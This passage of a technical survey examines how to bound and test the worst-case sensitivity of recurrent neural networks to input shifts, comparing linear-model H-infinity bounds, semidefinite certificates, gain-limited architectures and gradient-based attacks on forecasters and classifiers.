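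Another option is to estimate the residual from data and accept some risk. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) sets limits that hold with a chosen probability. Conformal methods normally need calibration data that resemble the data in use, and an input shift violates that condition. Strässer and colleagues raise a similar objection to controllers that rely on a residual limit inferred from data, because the guarantee is valid only if the limit captures the true residual, which "can generally not be validated".

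They also note that linear Koopman models work well in many practical control tasks. A controller measures the real state at every step, so it can correct for a poor prediction, but a bound computed once before deployment gets no such correction.

### When the shift is small

The best argument for the linear model is that it only has to describe small changes, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. For observables that respond linearly to the input, one of Heeg and Worthmann's error bounds grows with the square of the region's diameter, so halving the diameter cuts the bound to a quarter or less.

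Whether a shift is small enough depends on how far it moves the numbers that enter the gates. If the number entering a forget gate changes by Δ, the memory length 1/(1 − forget) changes by at most a factor of e^Δ. A change of 0.1 lengthens the memory by at most 11%, and a change of 0.7 can double it. The slope of tanh can change by a factor of up to e^{2Δ}, or 22% for a change of 0.1. So a shift that moves every gate's input by less than about 0.1 counts as small, though the errors can still compound over many steps. In the tanh example, the shift of −0.3 moves the number inside the function by about 0.17 and makes the true deviation 20% larger than the linear limit.

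An operator can check this for recorded windows by running the shifted inputs through the network and inspecting the gates. The defence is unlikely to cover every shift that Termehchi and colleagues test, since the largest is about thirty times the smallest.

The bound can also fail for small shifts, because a single A and B have to describe the network at all times, even if its memory is longer in some windows than in others. Suppose a leaky memory keeps 50% of its state per step in half of the windows and 90% in the rest, with independent random inputs. Least squares gives A = 0.82 and a gain of 5.5. But in the 90% windows, a constant offset over 96 steps produces a deviation whose energy norm is 9.3 times that of the offset, however small the offset is.

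This error is easy to detect. For a given 96-hour input window, the derivatives of the electricity forecaster's 24 hourly forecasts with respect to its 96 hourly inputs form a 24-by-96 matrix, which standard software computes exactly. The matrix's largest singular value is the network's true gain for very small shifts to that window. If this gain exceeds the linear model's norm from disturbance to forecast for any recorded window, the bound is false for the network even for arbitrarily small shifts. If it never does, this result supports the bound, but only for small shifts to those windows.

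### The remaining assumptions

| Assumption | Can an operator check it? |
|---|---|
| The fitted model is stable | Yes, from the eigenvalues of A |
| Both runs start from the same state | Yes. It holds if the network resets its state before each window |
| The readout is Lipschitz continuous | Yes. For the electricity forecaster's linear readout, the constant is the length of its weight vector |
| The recorded states represent how the network behaves after the shift | Only partly, by running it on simulated shifts |
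| The disturbance stays within α | Only with records of real input pairs, and then only for past shifts |

A network that runs continuously may already have a deviation when the comparison starts. In a stable linear model, this starting deviation adds a fixed amount to the bound. For the leaky memory with a = 0.9, the energy norm of the deviation rises by at most 1/√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.3 times the starting deviation.

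Checking that the fitted model is stable doesn't show that the network is, because a shift can push the network into states that the recordings never reached. Consider

h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t)

With zero input, this network can rest at 0.86 or at −0.86. Near 0.86 its local linear model is stable and has a gain of 0.22. A single disturbance of −3 pushes the state below zero, and the state then moves to −0.86 and stays there, even though every later input is normal. The linear model limits the energy norm of the deviation to 0.65. The true norm is about 16.6 after 96 steps and keeps growing, so this network has no finite energy gain. A recurrent network that has to store whether an event has happened may learn to switch between two resting states in this way.

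Termehchi and colleagues fit A and B to test data from 25 November to the end of December 2018. The network was trained on data from January to mid-September, but the linear model describes only its behaviour in early winter, so ordinary summer readings may lie outside the range of the fit. This weakness would be easy to fix by fitting the model to recordings of the network running on the whole year's data and on deliberately shifted inputs. Testing the resulting model on windows left out of the fit would also provide the missing error figure.

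## Can the worst case be bounded without a linear model?

For many networks it can, if we bound the response of the nonlinear network itself. The quantity to bound is the incremental gain. Run the network on two input sequences, x and x′, from the same starting state, and divide the energy norm of the difference in outputs by the energy norm of the difference in inputs. The incremental gain is the largest ratio that any pair of sequences can produce, and a certificate is a proved upper bound γ on it. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, also allow for different starting states:

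‖y − y′‖² ≤ γ² ‖x − x′‖² + a term that depends only on the two starting states

The inequality has to hold for every pair of sequences and every length.

Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) point out in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* that the difference between two runs of a stable linear system obeys the same linear equation as the runs themselves. The incremental gain therefore equals the H-infinity norm. In a nonlinear network, the same disturbance can do more harm on some inputs than on others, and a certificate has to cover every input.

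An ordinary energy gain is not enough to bound the effect of an input shift, because it compares each output only with zero. The function y = x sin(10x) has an ordinary gain of 1, since its output is never larger in magnitude than its input. But near x = 0.628 its slope is 6.3, so a small shift in the input there moves the output 6.3 times as far.

### One inequality per neuron

The function tanh never gets steeper than 1 and never slopes downwards. If the number inside it changes by v, its output changes by some w between 0 and v. In one line,

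w (v − w) ≥ 0

This is the slope restriction. It also holds for the sigmoid and for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take the scalar network from before, h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t). If δ_t is the state deviation, the number inside tanh changes by v_t = 0.9 δ_{t-1} + 0.5 d_t, and the slope restriction gives δ_t (v_t − δ_t) ≥ 0. Now consider

25 d_t² − δ_t² − (9 δ_t² − 9 δ_{t-1}²) = 20 δ_t (v_t − δ_t) + 9 (δ_t − δ_{t-1})² + (δ_t − 5 d_t)²

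(Substituting for v_t and multiplying out confirms this.) The first term on the right is nonnegative because of the slope restriction, and the other two are squares. If the starting states are equal, summing over all steps reduces the bracket on the left to nine times the final squared deviation. The energy of the deviation is therefore at most 25 times that of the disturbance, so the gain is at most 5, the same limit as in the previous section.

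A small enough constant offset, held for long enough around a state of zero, gives a gain as close to 5 as we like, so 5 is the true incremental gain.

With many neurons, a matrix P replaces the 9, and each neuron gets its own nonnegative multiplier in place of the 20. When the network's weights are fixed, the condition is linear in P, the multipliers and γ², so finding the smallest γ² is a semidefinite program. This is a convex problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Without the neuron terms, the condition reduces to the bounded real lemma.

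The multipliers let the solver account for how the neurons are connected. Suppose one neuron computes tanh(0.5 x_t) and a second computes tanh of twice the first neuron's previous value. The recurrent weight matrix has norm 2, so a bound based only on this norm would allow deviations to double at every step. But nothing feeds back to the first neuron, and the program can certify a gain of √1.25 ≈ 1.12, which is exact.

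When a network has no finite gain, the program has no solution. This happens for the network with two resting states, tanh(1.5 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t), whose local linear model gave a gain of 0.22. Manchester and colleagues warn that recurrent networks with sigmoid neurons can even be chaotic, meaning that their states stay within fixed limits but nearby runs rapidly separate.

The certificate can still be loose because the proof uses only tanh's slope limits, so the bound must hold for every function with slopes between 0 and 1, including some that would give the network a larger gain. Some looseness is hard to avoid because computing the exact gain is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

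### Certifying a fixed window

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, apply the same idea to a plain recurrent network over N steps. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network into a feedforward one with N layers that share the same weights. It has four steps:

1. Stack all the inputs and the starting state into one long input vector.
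2. Write down the desired claim, that the squared change in the final output minus ρ times the squared change in the input vector is never positive.
3. Add the slope inequality of each neuron at each step, times a nonnegative multiplier.
4. Find the smallest ρ for which this sum is never positive, whatever values the hidden states take.

The square root of ρ is the certificate. Step 3 is needed because the claim in step 2 fails if the hidden states can vary freely, since the output could then change without any change in the input. In a real run, the added terms are never negative, so if the whole sum is never positive, the claim from step 2 must hold.

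The certificate also covers errors in the starting state, because that state is part of the input vector. For the scalar network, the bound on the final state after one step is 1.03 with such errors and 0.5 without them. After ten steps the bounds are 1.13 and 1.08, and both approach 1.15. Hamelbeck and Schiffer stress that starting errors matter for controllers that restart their model often, because these controllers only run the early steps. They object that the 2020 method of Revay and colleagues ignores starting errors, but this seems too strong, because the proof includes an explicit term for them. In the scalar example, that term is nine times the squared starting deviation.

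The limit of 1.15 is much smaller than 5 because RNN-SDP bounds only the output at the last step. This limit corresponds to the energy-to-peak gain from the section on the H-infinity norm. To cover every step of a window, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve one program for each length from 1 to N and keep the largest result.

They choose the last step, arguing that a gain for the whole output sequence can hide the sensitivity of early outputs. In their example, the inputs change by 4 and then 3, and the outputs by 5 and then 0. The ratio for the whole sequence is 1, although the first step alone has a ratio of 1.25. But the worst-case ratio for the whole sequence is at least 1.25, because changing only the first input still changes the first output by 5. A better reason to bound single steps is that an operator may care about the largest error at any one time.

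Unrolling makes the program large. For a plain network with one input and 128 neurons, a 96-step window gives a matrix with 12,512 rows, and there are 96 programs to solve. The earlier certificate, which covers sequences of every length, needs a matrix with only 257 rows. But that certificate exists only if the network is stable for all inputs. The gain over a fixed window is always finite, but without stability it can keep growing as the window lengthens, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer train their networks with a penalty that pushes the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1.

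For 100 such networks, which predict the water levels of three connected tanks, the bounds exceeded the largest gain found by gradient search by less than 1% for one step and by about 30% for long sequences. Limiting the inputs to between −1 and 1, which allows tighter slope limits for each neuron, lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average, because that range still includes the inputs near zero, where tanh is steepest. A range that excludes those inputs lowers the bound far more. In the scalar network with inputs between 1.7 and 2.3, the slope limit of 0.127 from the previous section gives a gain of at most 0.127 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.127 × 0.9) = 0.072. The linear model gave the same figure only after a correction for its fitting error.

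### Why LSTMs are harder

An LSTM multiplies its forget gate by its cell state, so the effect of a change in the gate depends on how large the cell state is. The slope restriction covers each gate, but no fixed slope limit captures this dependence.

Conditions for incremental input-to-state stability handle the product by first bounding the cell state. Schoellig and colleagues list this stability among the guarantees available for recurrent models in control. Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite published conditions for LSTMs and for gated recurrent units, which have a simpler gated design.

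Such a condition is easy to derive for a single layer. If the forget gate never exceeds F for the permitted inputs, the cell state never exceeds 1/(1 − F) once it has started from zero. Compare two runs with cell states c and c′ and forget gates f and f′. The products differ by

f c − f′ c′ = f (c − c′) + c′ (f − f′)

The first part is at most F times the old difference in cell states. In the second part, c′ is at most 1/(1 − F), and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. If all four recurrent weight matrices have norm u and the two runs receive the same inputs, then

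change in c ≤ F × (previous change in c) + k × (previous change in h)
change in h ≤ change in c + (u/4) × (previous change in h)

with k = u (0.25/(1 − F) + 1.25). Both changes fade if u is below 4 and

k < (1 − F)(1 − u/4)

This requires u below about 0.026 for F = 0.9 and below about 0.0004 for F = 0.99. The requirement gets stricter so quickly because a long memory both slows the decay and raises the limit on the cell state. Few LSTMs that need a long memory are likely to meet it unless training enforces it.

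The condition also bounds the network's response to a disturbance, but the bound can be very loose. With one unit, F = 0.9, u = 0.02 and input weights of 0.5, the same inequalities allow the hidden state to change by up to 77 times the largest disturbance. A hidden value can never change by more than 2, so the bound is informative only for disturbances below 0.026. It is loose because the derivation combines worst cases that can't persist together. The cell state can stay near its limit of 10 only if the forget gate stays near 0.9, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.09 instead of its maximum of 0.25.

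Published conditions can treat each weight matrix separately, which helps when some are smaller than others. They must still limit the product of the gate and the cell state, so long memory remains a problem.

### Building the limit into the network

Another approach is to choose γ first and then train a network that cannot exceed it. For a leaky memory s_t = a s_{t-1} + b x_t with a between 0 and 1, we can write

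a = σ(θ₁),  b = γ (1 − a) tanh(θ₂)

and train θ₁ and θ₂ instead of a and b. The gain is |b|/(1 − a), which stays below γ whatever values θ₁ and θ₂ take. Ordinary gradient descent can then change them freely.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do this for a large family of nonlinear networks. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, connects a linear system to a layer of slope-restricted neurons in a loop. The neurons may also depend on one another within a time step:

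w = σ(D w + C s + E x + b)

Here σ is any slope-restricted function, and the network solves this equation at each step. A deep feedforward network is a special case in which D passes values from each layer to the next.

To guarantee the gain, they choose any matrix X and form XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, which is always positive definite. They add terms that contain γ and read the network's weights off the blocks of the resulting matrix, so the weights automatically satisfy the gain condition. Training their 2020 model required checking matrix inequalities, and each pass through the data took twice as long as for an LSTM.

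They tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing made the structure vibrate, and three accelerometers recorded the response. Each model had about 118,000 parameters. These are the results for RENs whose neurons form no loops within a step:

| Guaranteed gain | Observed gain | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
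| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| No chosen limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tightest limit nearly doubled the test error, but a limit of 60 halved the observed gain and added only 2.3 percentage points to the test error. For each network with a chosen limit, the true gain lies between the values in the first two columns. Those values are close at a limit of 10, so the guarantee is nearly tight there, but they are far apart at 100, which means that either the guarantee is loose or the search missed the worst inputs.

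An ordinary RNN and an LSTM of similar size were far more sensitive to a small adversarial disturbance, with gains of 980 and 290 (not necessarily in that order), compared with 37 and 8.6 for two gain-limited RENs. Without a tight limit, the RENs also fitted the data slightly better than the LSTM, so the LSTM's extra sensitivity did not make it more accurate here. These results date from 2021 and come from modelling a vibrating aircraft, which is a different task from forecasting a building's electricity use.

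RENs are slow because they must solve an equation at each time step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces that equation with a deep feedforward network, connected in a loop with a linear system. The network's gain must be at most 1, and the linear system's gain must be below 1 on the path that feeds the network, so deviations shrink each time they go round the loop. Training adjusts both parts together, which makes these limits less restrictive than they look. In tests on system modelling, state estimation, control and image classification, R2DNs performed about as well as RENs and were up to ten times faster.

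### Gain limits for deep state-space models

Deep state-space models, which are popular for long sequences, alternate linear recurrent layers with nonlinear functions that have no memory. The H-infinity norm applies directly to the linear layers. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) uses the bounded real lemma to give each linear layer a known gain γ_i. The layer and the nonlinear function after it form a block. If the function has a Lipschitz constant ζ_i and the block's input is added to its output, the block's gain is at most γ_i ζ_i + 1. *L2RU* multiplies these bounds across all blocks and scales the final linear map to keep the whole model within a prescribed gain.

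Massai and colleagues define this gain relative to zero, which alone would not bound the effect of an input shift. But each factor in the product also bounds the difference between two runs, so the same number is a valid incremental gain.

The product can overestimate the amplification, because the layers may never reach their worst cases on the same input. In a six-layer model where every γ_i ζ_i is 1, the product is 2⁶ = 64. The final map then has to shrink the signal to make up for amplification that may not happen.

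Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the linear layer. One can represent almost every square linear system within the gain limit, but it has to process a sequence step by step. The other has a diagonal state matrix, which allows fast parallel computation, but it cannot represent some systems within the limit. They trained both to imitate a linear system with eight state values and a gain of 3. When the limit was somewhat above 3, the first version recovered the true gain. The diagonal version's guarantee was valid but excluded the best-fitting model. Its gain stayed well below 3 even with much looser limits, and its predictions were less accurate.

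Control engineers want such models because they can use a known gain to show that a feedback loop is stable. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses *L2RU* models as controllers for nonlinear systems. Barbara and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested gain-limited state-space models at scale.

### Certificates for very deep networks

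The size of a full semidefinite program grows with the number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) studies a trained feedforward network in a loop with a linear system. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full program worked for 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers.

The alternative that takes the least computation replaces the whole network with a single number, its Lipschitz constant, and applies a small-gain argument. This discards all information about which directions the network amplifies and how they line up with the linear system. Wang and colleagues keep part of that information. They use a fast Lipschitz method for all but the last layer and pass its result, as matrices, to a small program that contains the last layer and the linear system. If the program fails,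 they adjust the matrices and try again.

For a loop with 60 layers, the full program gave a gain of 6.41, their method 6.46 and the best small-gain test 7.14. With 5,000 layers, the full program could not be solved; their method gave 6.92 and the best small-gain test 7.61. In a simulated spacecraft docking, the full program gave 1.15, their method 1.23 and the best small-gain test 1.79.

These tests concern controllers, but the loop has the same structure as an R2DN, and a plain recurrent network fits it too, so the analysis could certify trained networks of both types. It doesn't cover an LSTM, because the products of gates and states don't satisfy the slope restriction.

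### Compared with the linear model

| Method | Valid for the network itself? | Tightness | Size in the tests | Needs a new or retrained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear model and H-infinity norm | Only with a proved limit on the fitting error | Can be below the true gain | LSTM with 512 state values | No |
| RNN-SDP | Yes, for plain recurrent networks over a fixed window | Under 1% to about 30% above gradient search | 100 steps | No, but long windows need a stable network |
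| Stability condition for LSTMs | Yes, within the permitted inputs | Very loose for long memory | Needs only gate limits and weight norms | Often |
| REN | Yes | 9% to 65% above the observed gain on F-16 data | About 118,000 parameters | Yes |
| *L2RU* | Yes | Can be exact for one linear layer, looser for a stack | 8 state values in the linear test | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for a feedforward network in a loop with a linear system | 7% above the full program for docking | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | No |

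Of the methods compared here, only the linear model gives a moderate number for almost any trained LSTM, but it is also the only one that may underestimate the worst case. An operator who can't retrain the electricity forecaster is unlikely to get a certificate from any of these methods that is both valid and useful. The stability condition is worth a quick check because it needs only the weights and the input range, but a network that remembers daily patterns will probably fail it.

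If the operator can retrain the network, a REN or an R2DN is the more promising choice. The operator can train several with different limits and compare their errors on ordinary data, as in the F-16 table. The chosen limit applies to all inputs, including ones that no building would produce, so some of the accuracy may be lost to protection that the operator doesn't need.

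## What do tests find, and how do the results compare with the bounds?

The observed gain is the largest ratio of output change to disturbance in a set of tests. It is a lower bound on the network's true gain, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

The H-infinity norm of a fitted linear model can be higher or lower than the network's true worst-case gain. If even one test finds a ratio of output change to input shift above the norm, the norm is not a bound for the network. Lower ratios support the bound only to the extent that the tests came close to the worst case.

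### The load-forecasting experiment

Termehchi and colleagues tested their bound on the electricity forecaster described earlier. Using a year of hourly readings from a building in California, they trained the network on the first 70%, validated it on the next 20% and added disturbances to the last 10%.

No reading could change by more than a peak limit a, which ranged from 0.08 to 2.55 kilowatts. (They call this limit α. Here α remains the limit on the energy norm, which is √96 a for one input window.) They simulated three kinds of shift:

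- **Uniform:** each reading changes by a random amount between −a and a, like sensor noise.
- **Fixed magnitude:** each reading changes by exactly a, with a random sign. They describe this as the worst case.
- **Mixture:** each reading has a 70% chance of a change of at most 0.1a and a 30% chance of a change of up to a. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 12 hours then smooths the whole disturbance. This should represent occasional sensor spikes on top of ordinary noise.

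The root mean square forecast error rose by 0.05 kilowatts under the smallest shifts and by up to 2.7 kilowatts under the largest. The measured change in loss never exceeded the bound, which was tighter for the fixed-magnitude shift than for the other two.

The energy of the disturbances largely explains this order. The bound allows for an energy norm of up to 9.8a over the 96 input hours, and the fixed-magnitude shift reaches that limit. The uniform shift has a typical energy norm of about 5.7a. The mixture has only about 0.5a, because the filter averages independent changes over many hours and most of them cancel. This averaging also flattens the spikes that the mixture should represent.

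The experiment is a weak test of the norm because a large part of the bound doesn't depend on the network. The disturbance changes the 24 hours to be forecast as well as the inputs, and the term β = α allows for this. This term alone allows the root mean square error per hour to rise by 9.8a/√24 = 2a. For the largest shift, that is 5.1 kilowatts, and the error rose by at most 2.7 kilowatts. For the smallest, it is 0.16 kilowatts, and the error rose by 0.05 kilowatts. The bound would therefore have held for both shifts even if the computed norm had been zero.

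Some of the measured rise doesn't come from the network either, because no forecaster can predict random signs. If a forecaster was perfect before the largest fixed-magnitude shift and its forecasts didn't change, its error would still rise from 0 to 2.55 kilowatts. A better test of the norm would disturb only the inputs and compare the change in the forecast with Gγα, the limit derived earlier without the window factor.

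### Why random signs are not the worst case

The coin-toss example in the first section showed that random errors partly cancel in a leaky memory. With A = 0.9, B = 0.1 and disturbances of size 1, random signs give a root mean square deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.81) = 0.229, while a constant sign gives a deviation that approaches 1. Over a 96-step window, the energy norm of the deviation is about 2.2 for random signs and 9.1 for a constant sign. Both disturbances have the same peak and energy norms, but random signs spread their energy over all frequencies, and this model passes only low frequencies at full strength.

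Tests with random signs can also underestimate how strongly a resonant system responds. In the resonant example from the section on the H-infinity norm, random signs produce a root mean square deviation of 4.8, while a disturbance of the same size that switches sign about every six steps, in time with the system's own oscillation, produces about 19.

More random draws hardly help, but testing a constant offset in each direction and a few sine or square waves takes little computing time and covers the worst cases of both examples.

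### The comparison with a Hellinger-distance bound

Termehchi and colleagues also compared their bound with one that Weber and colleagues published in 2022. It measures a shift by the Hellinger distance H, which depends on how much two distributions overlap. For probability densities p and q,

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

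The comparison used two shifts, one that added a fixed disturbance vector and one that added independent Gaussian noise at each step. The Hellinger method requires the data distribution, so Termehchi and colleagues approximated it with a mixture of Gaussians. Their bound was much tighter wherever both methods gave a finite result. The Hellinger bound became infinite for shifts above about 0.35 kilowatts.

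For long sequences, the Hellinger distance approaches its maximum even when each reading shifts only a little. Suppose the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Moving one reading by 0.5 gives H² = 0.03, but moving all 96 by 0.5 gives H² = 0.95, and the distributions barely overlap. The energy norm still distinguishes larger shifts from smaller ones once the overlap is gone.

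The two bounds offer different guarantees. The Hellinger method of Weber and colleagues treats the network as a black box, so its bound applies to the real LSTM if the assumed distributions are correct. The linear model's bound is smaller, but it may be too low for the real LSTM. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which bound an operator should prefer for small shifts, and the Hellinger method gives no useful bound for larger ones.

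### Random sampling and gradient search

Hamelbeck and Schiffer measured how much random testing misses. They had computed RNN-SDP certificates for 100 plain recurrent networks, and they estimated the gain of the same networks in two other ways, for sequences of 1 to 100 steps.

The random test used ten million input sequences with values between −1 and 1, added a little Gaussian noise to each and kept the largest ratio. The gradient search adjusted both the input sequence and the disturbance, step by step, in the direction that raised the ratio fastest. It ran from five random starting points and kept the largest ratio.

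Random sampling found a lower gain than gradient search, and the gap grew with sequence length. For one step, the certificate is within 1% of the gain found by gradient search, so the true gain is known almost exactly. For long sequences, the two differ by about 30%, so either the certificate is loose or the search missed the worst inputs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think that approximations add up in the certificate, which is plausible, but a search from five starting points could have missed a worse disturbance.

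The disturbances that gradient search found show why random sampling does so badly. In a 100-step sequence, the two inputs are identical at first and differ only near the end, where a difference can still affect the last output. Random noise is spread over all 100 steps, and most of its effect has faded by the end. For the leaky memory with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, any disturbance of length 1 reaches the true worst case, but at length 100 the best of ten million random disturbances reaches only about half of it.

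### Gradient attacks on forecasters

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how the loss would change with each reading, then moves every reading by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction, all in a single step. For the leaky memory, the harmful direction is the same at every time step, so FGSM finds the constant offset immediately. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random disturbance, takes many smaller steps and cuts the disturbance back whenever it exceeds the limit. This helps when the harmful direction changes as the disturbance changes.

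A forecaster that runs every hour on the last 96 readings uses each reading in up to 96 windows. Most attacks compute a separate disturbance for each window, so they may require the same reading to be raised in one window and lowered in the next. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) allows only one disturbance per reading. Its attack adds up the gradients from all windows that contain a reading before changing it.

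The attack targeted four forecasters, including the recurrent SegRNN, and could change each reading by at most 10% of its value. On data from electricity transformers, it raised SegRNN's mean squared error by 10.6%, compared with 6.6% for FGSM and 4.7% for PGD. The 10.6% increase is equivalent to about 5% in root mean squared error, which is modest for an attack on every reading.

On road-traffic data, PGD and four attacks designed for time series did not raise SegRNN's error, and some lowered it, while the new attack raised it significantly. The comparison favours the new attack because Su and colleagues adapted the others by randomly picking one of the conflicting values for each reading. Even so, a tester who used only the adapted PGD would have wrongly concluded that SegRNN was safe on these data.

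A window-by-window norm bound still holds for an attacker limited to one disturbance per reading, but the restriction doesn't make the bound tighter. An attack search can include such limits. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), for example, the attack stops once its detection statistic passes a threshold, so the tests cover only attacks that the detector would miss.

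Attackers can also target networks that detect faults. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) applies the FGSM and PGD attacks to LSTM and transformer models that detect unusual daily patterns of electricity use. Both attacks use gradients that depend on the model's weights, so the two models receive different disturbances and may differ in vulnerability.

### Gradient attacks on classifiers

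In a classifier, a small change in the output does no harm until another class takes the lead. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a plain recurrent network that reads images of handwritten digits one row at a time:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
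| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 10% |

The last row shows what a random guess among ten digits would achieve. The attack computes each change from the current input and the network's current state. It doesn't need later inputs, so an attacker could use it on a live signal.

A guarantee for a classifier requires both a bound on the gain and the winning class's lead. Suppose the winning score is 2 points ahead of the runner-up, and the gain from the disturbance to this lead is certified to be at most 10. Then no disturbance with an energy norm below 0.2 can change the answer. A change of 0.1 in each of the 784 pixels has an energy norm of 2.8, so guaranteeing that it can't change the answer would require a certified gain below about 0.7.

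A single gain for the whole network also doesn't show how inputs differ in vulnerability. When Deka and colleagues attacked a network that recognizes human activities from motion sensors, they fooled it on every recording of sitting or standing that they tried, but on only 21% of the recordings of lying down. An operator can use such a result to identify which cases need extra protection.

### Using the linear model to guide a search

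Even when the linear model's norm isn't a valid bound, testers can use the frequency where the model's gain peaks to choose which input shifts to try. If the peak is at zero frequency, they can start with constant offsets of both signs. If it is at one cycle per day, they can try a 24-hour wave with several starting times. They then run the real network with each shift on all recorded windows and start a gradient search from the most damaging shift.

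This would have shown that the bound fails for the saturated network in the section on the linear model's validity. That network's linear model is most sensitive to constant offsets. An offset of +2 moves the real state by only 0.04, well within the linear model's limit, but an offset of −2 moves it by more than nine times the limit, so two runs are enough to disprove the bound.

Engineers can also search for a linear system's worst disturbance without fitting a model. Over a fixed number of steps, the system multiplies the disturbance by a matrix G, whose largest singular value is the gain. The power method finds it in repeated rounds:

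1. Apply a disturbance and record the response.
2. Multiply the response by Gᵀ, the transpose of G.
3. Rescale the result to the original energy norm and use it as the next disturbance.

For a system with one input and one output, testers who don't know G can still do step 2 by reversing the response in time, feeding it through the system and reversing the result. *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties* (2019) proves that the method converges to the true gain from almost every starting disturbance.

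For the leaky memory over 96 steps, random signs typically give a ratio of 0.22. One round of the power method raises it to about 0.83, two rounds to 0.91 and five rounds to 0.95. The limit is 0.963. The disturbance that reaches this limit is a single hump. It starts at about 30% of its full height, peaks near step 44 and falls almost to zero by the end. A constant offset gives 0.93.

The H-infinity norm is 1, and the worst-case gain over any finite window stays below it. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (2018) notes that the gap typically shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps. For the leaky memory, doubling the window to 192 steps reduces the gap from 3.7% to 1.1%. *On the Approximation of Toeplitz Operators for Nonparametric H∞-norm Estimation* (2017) reports that the power method can need far more time steps than fitting a simple linear model to the system's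 response.

The other common approach is to try many frequencies and keep the most damaging one. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) points out that the power method implicitly does much the same, because each round concentrates the disturbance around the frequency of the peak.

Playing the response backwards doesn't work for a nonlinear network, but the tester can instead use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. Near a given input, the network's derivative matrix takes the place of G, and backpropagation multiplies a vector by the transpose of that matrix. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, and repeated rounds find the most damaging small disturbance for that input. For larger disturbances, the tester recomputes the derivatives as the disturbance grows, which makes the procedure a form of gradient search.

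If a supplier provides predictions but not weights, gradients aren't available. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) surveys methods that work without them. One fits a statistical model to the ratios already measured and uses it to choose the next input. Another assumes a limit on how fast the system's output can change with its input. With that limit, measurements can give a guarantee as well as a lower bound, but someone has to justify the limit first.

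### Coverage-guided testing

Gradient search can repeatedly reach the same few states and leave others untested. Coverage-guided testing records which internal behaviours the tests have reached and searches for inputs that reach new ones. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the first such tool for LSTMs, generates test cases by making small changes to existing inputs.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes the tool's coverage measures. Neuron and boundary coverage concern gate values, stepwise coverage concerns changes within one step, and temporal coverage concerns patterns over time. *RNN-Test* (2019) combines coverage with adversarial search and reports that the search worked better when guided by coverage of the network's states than by neuron coverage.

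Coverage could help with a weakness of the linear model, which describes only the states in its recordings. If a forget gate stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 while Termehchi and colleagues' method recorded a network, a coverage report would show that no test had reached values near 1. An input that drives the gate to 0.99 would make the memory last about fifty times as long as the linear model predicts, and the norm would not reflect this.

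Full test coverage doesn't put a bound on the gain. If we divide the range of each of 128 forget gates into ten intervals, a test suite can visit all 1,280 intervals. But the gates act together, and there are 10¹²⁸ combinations of intervals, far too many to test.

### Sensor faults and feedback

Some faults, such as a delayed signal or the switch from daily to hourly records in *HydroTuring*, are easier to simulate than to describe as bounded disturbances.

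*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) compares training methods that might protect forecasters against sensor faults. Training a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network on PGD attacks changed its worst-case mean squared error by −0.041, +0.090 and −0.007 in three runs with different random seeds. The same training changed the error of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, by −0.002 each time.

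The same protective training helped the GRU in two runs and harmed it in the third. Operators should therefore test the network they will deploy rather than rely on results for another network of the same design. A benchmark's worst case is also only the worst of the faults it tests.

In all these tests, the network's output has no effect on its later inputs, whereas a controller's actions change what it observes next. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, trained recurrent networks to imitate expert players of two Atari games and an expert controller of a simulated running robot. They then tested the networks as controllers under normal and shifted conditions.

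In the game Seaquest, the best networks under normal conditions tended to have high-rank recurrent weight matrices, which can carry many independent patterns from step to step. But across five kinds of shift, the best networks had low-rank matrices. Choosing a network by its normal score would therefore have worked poorly for shifted conditions.

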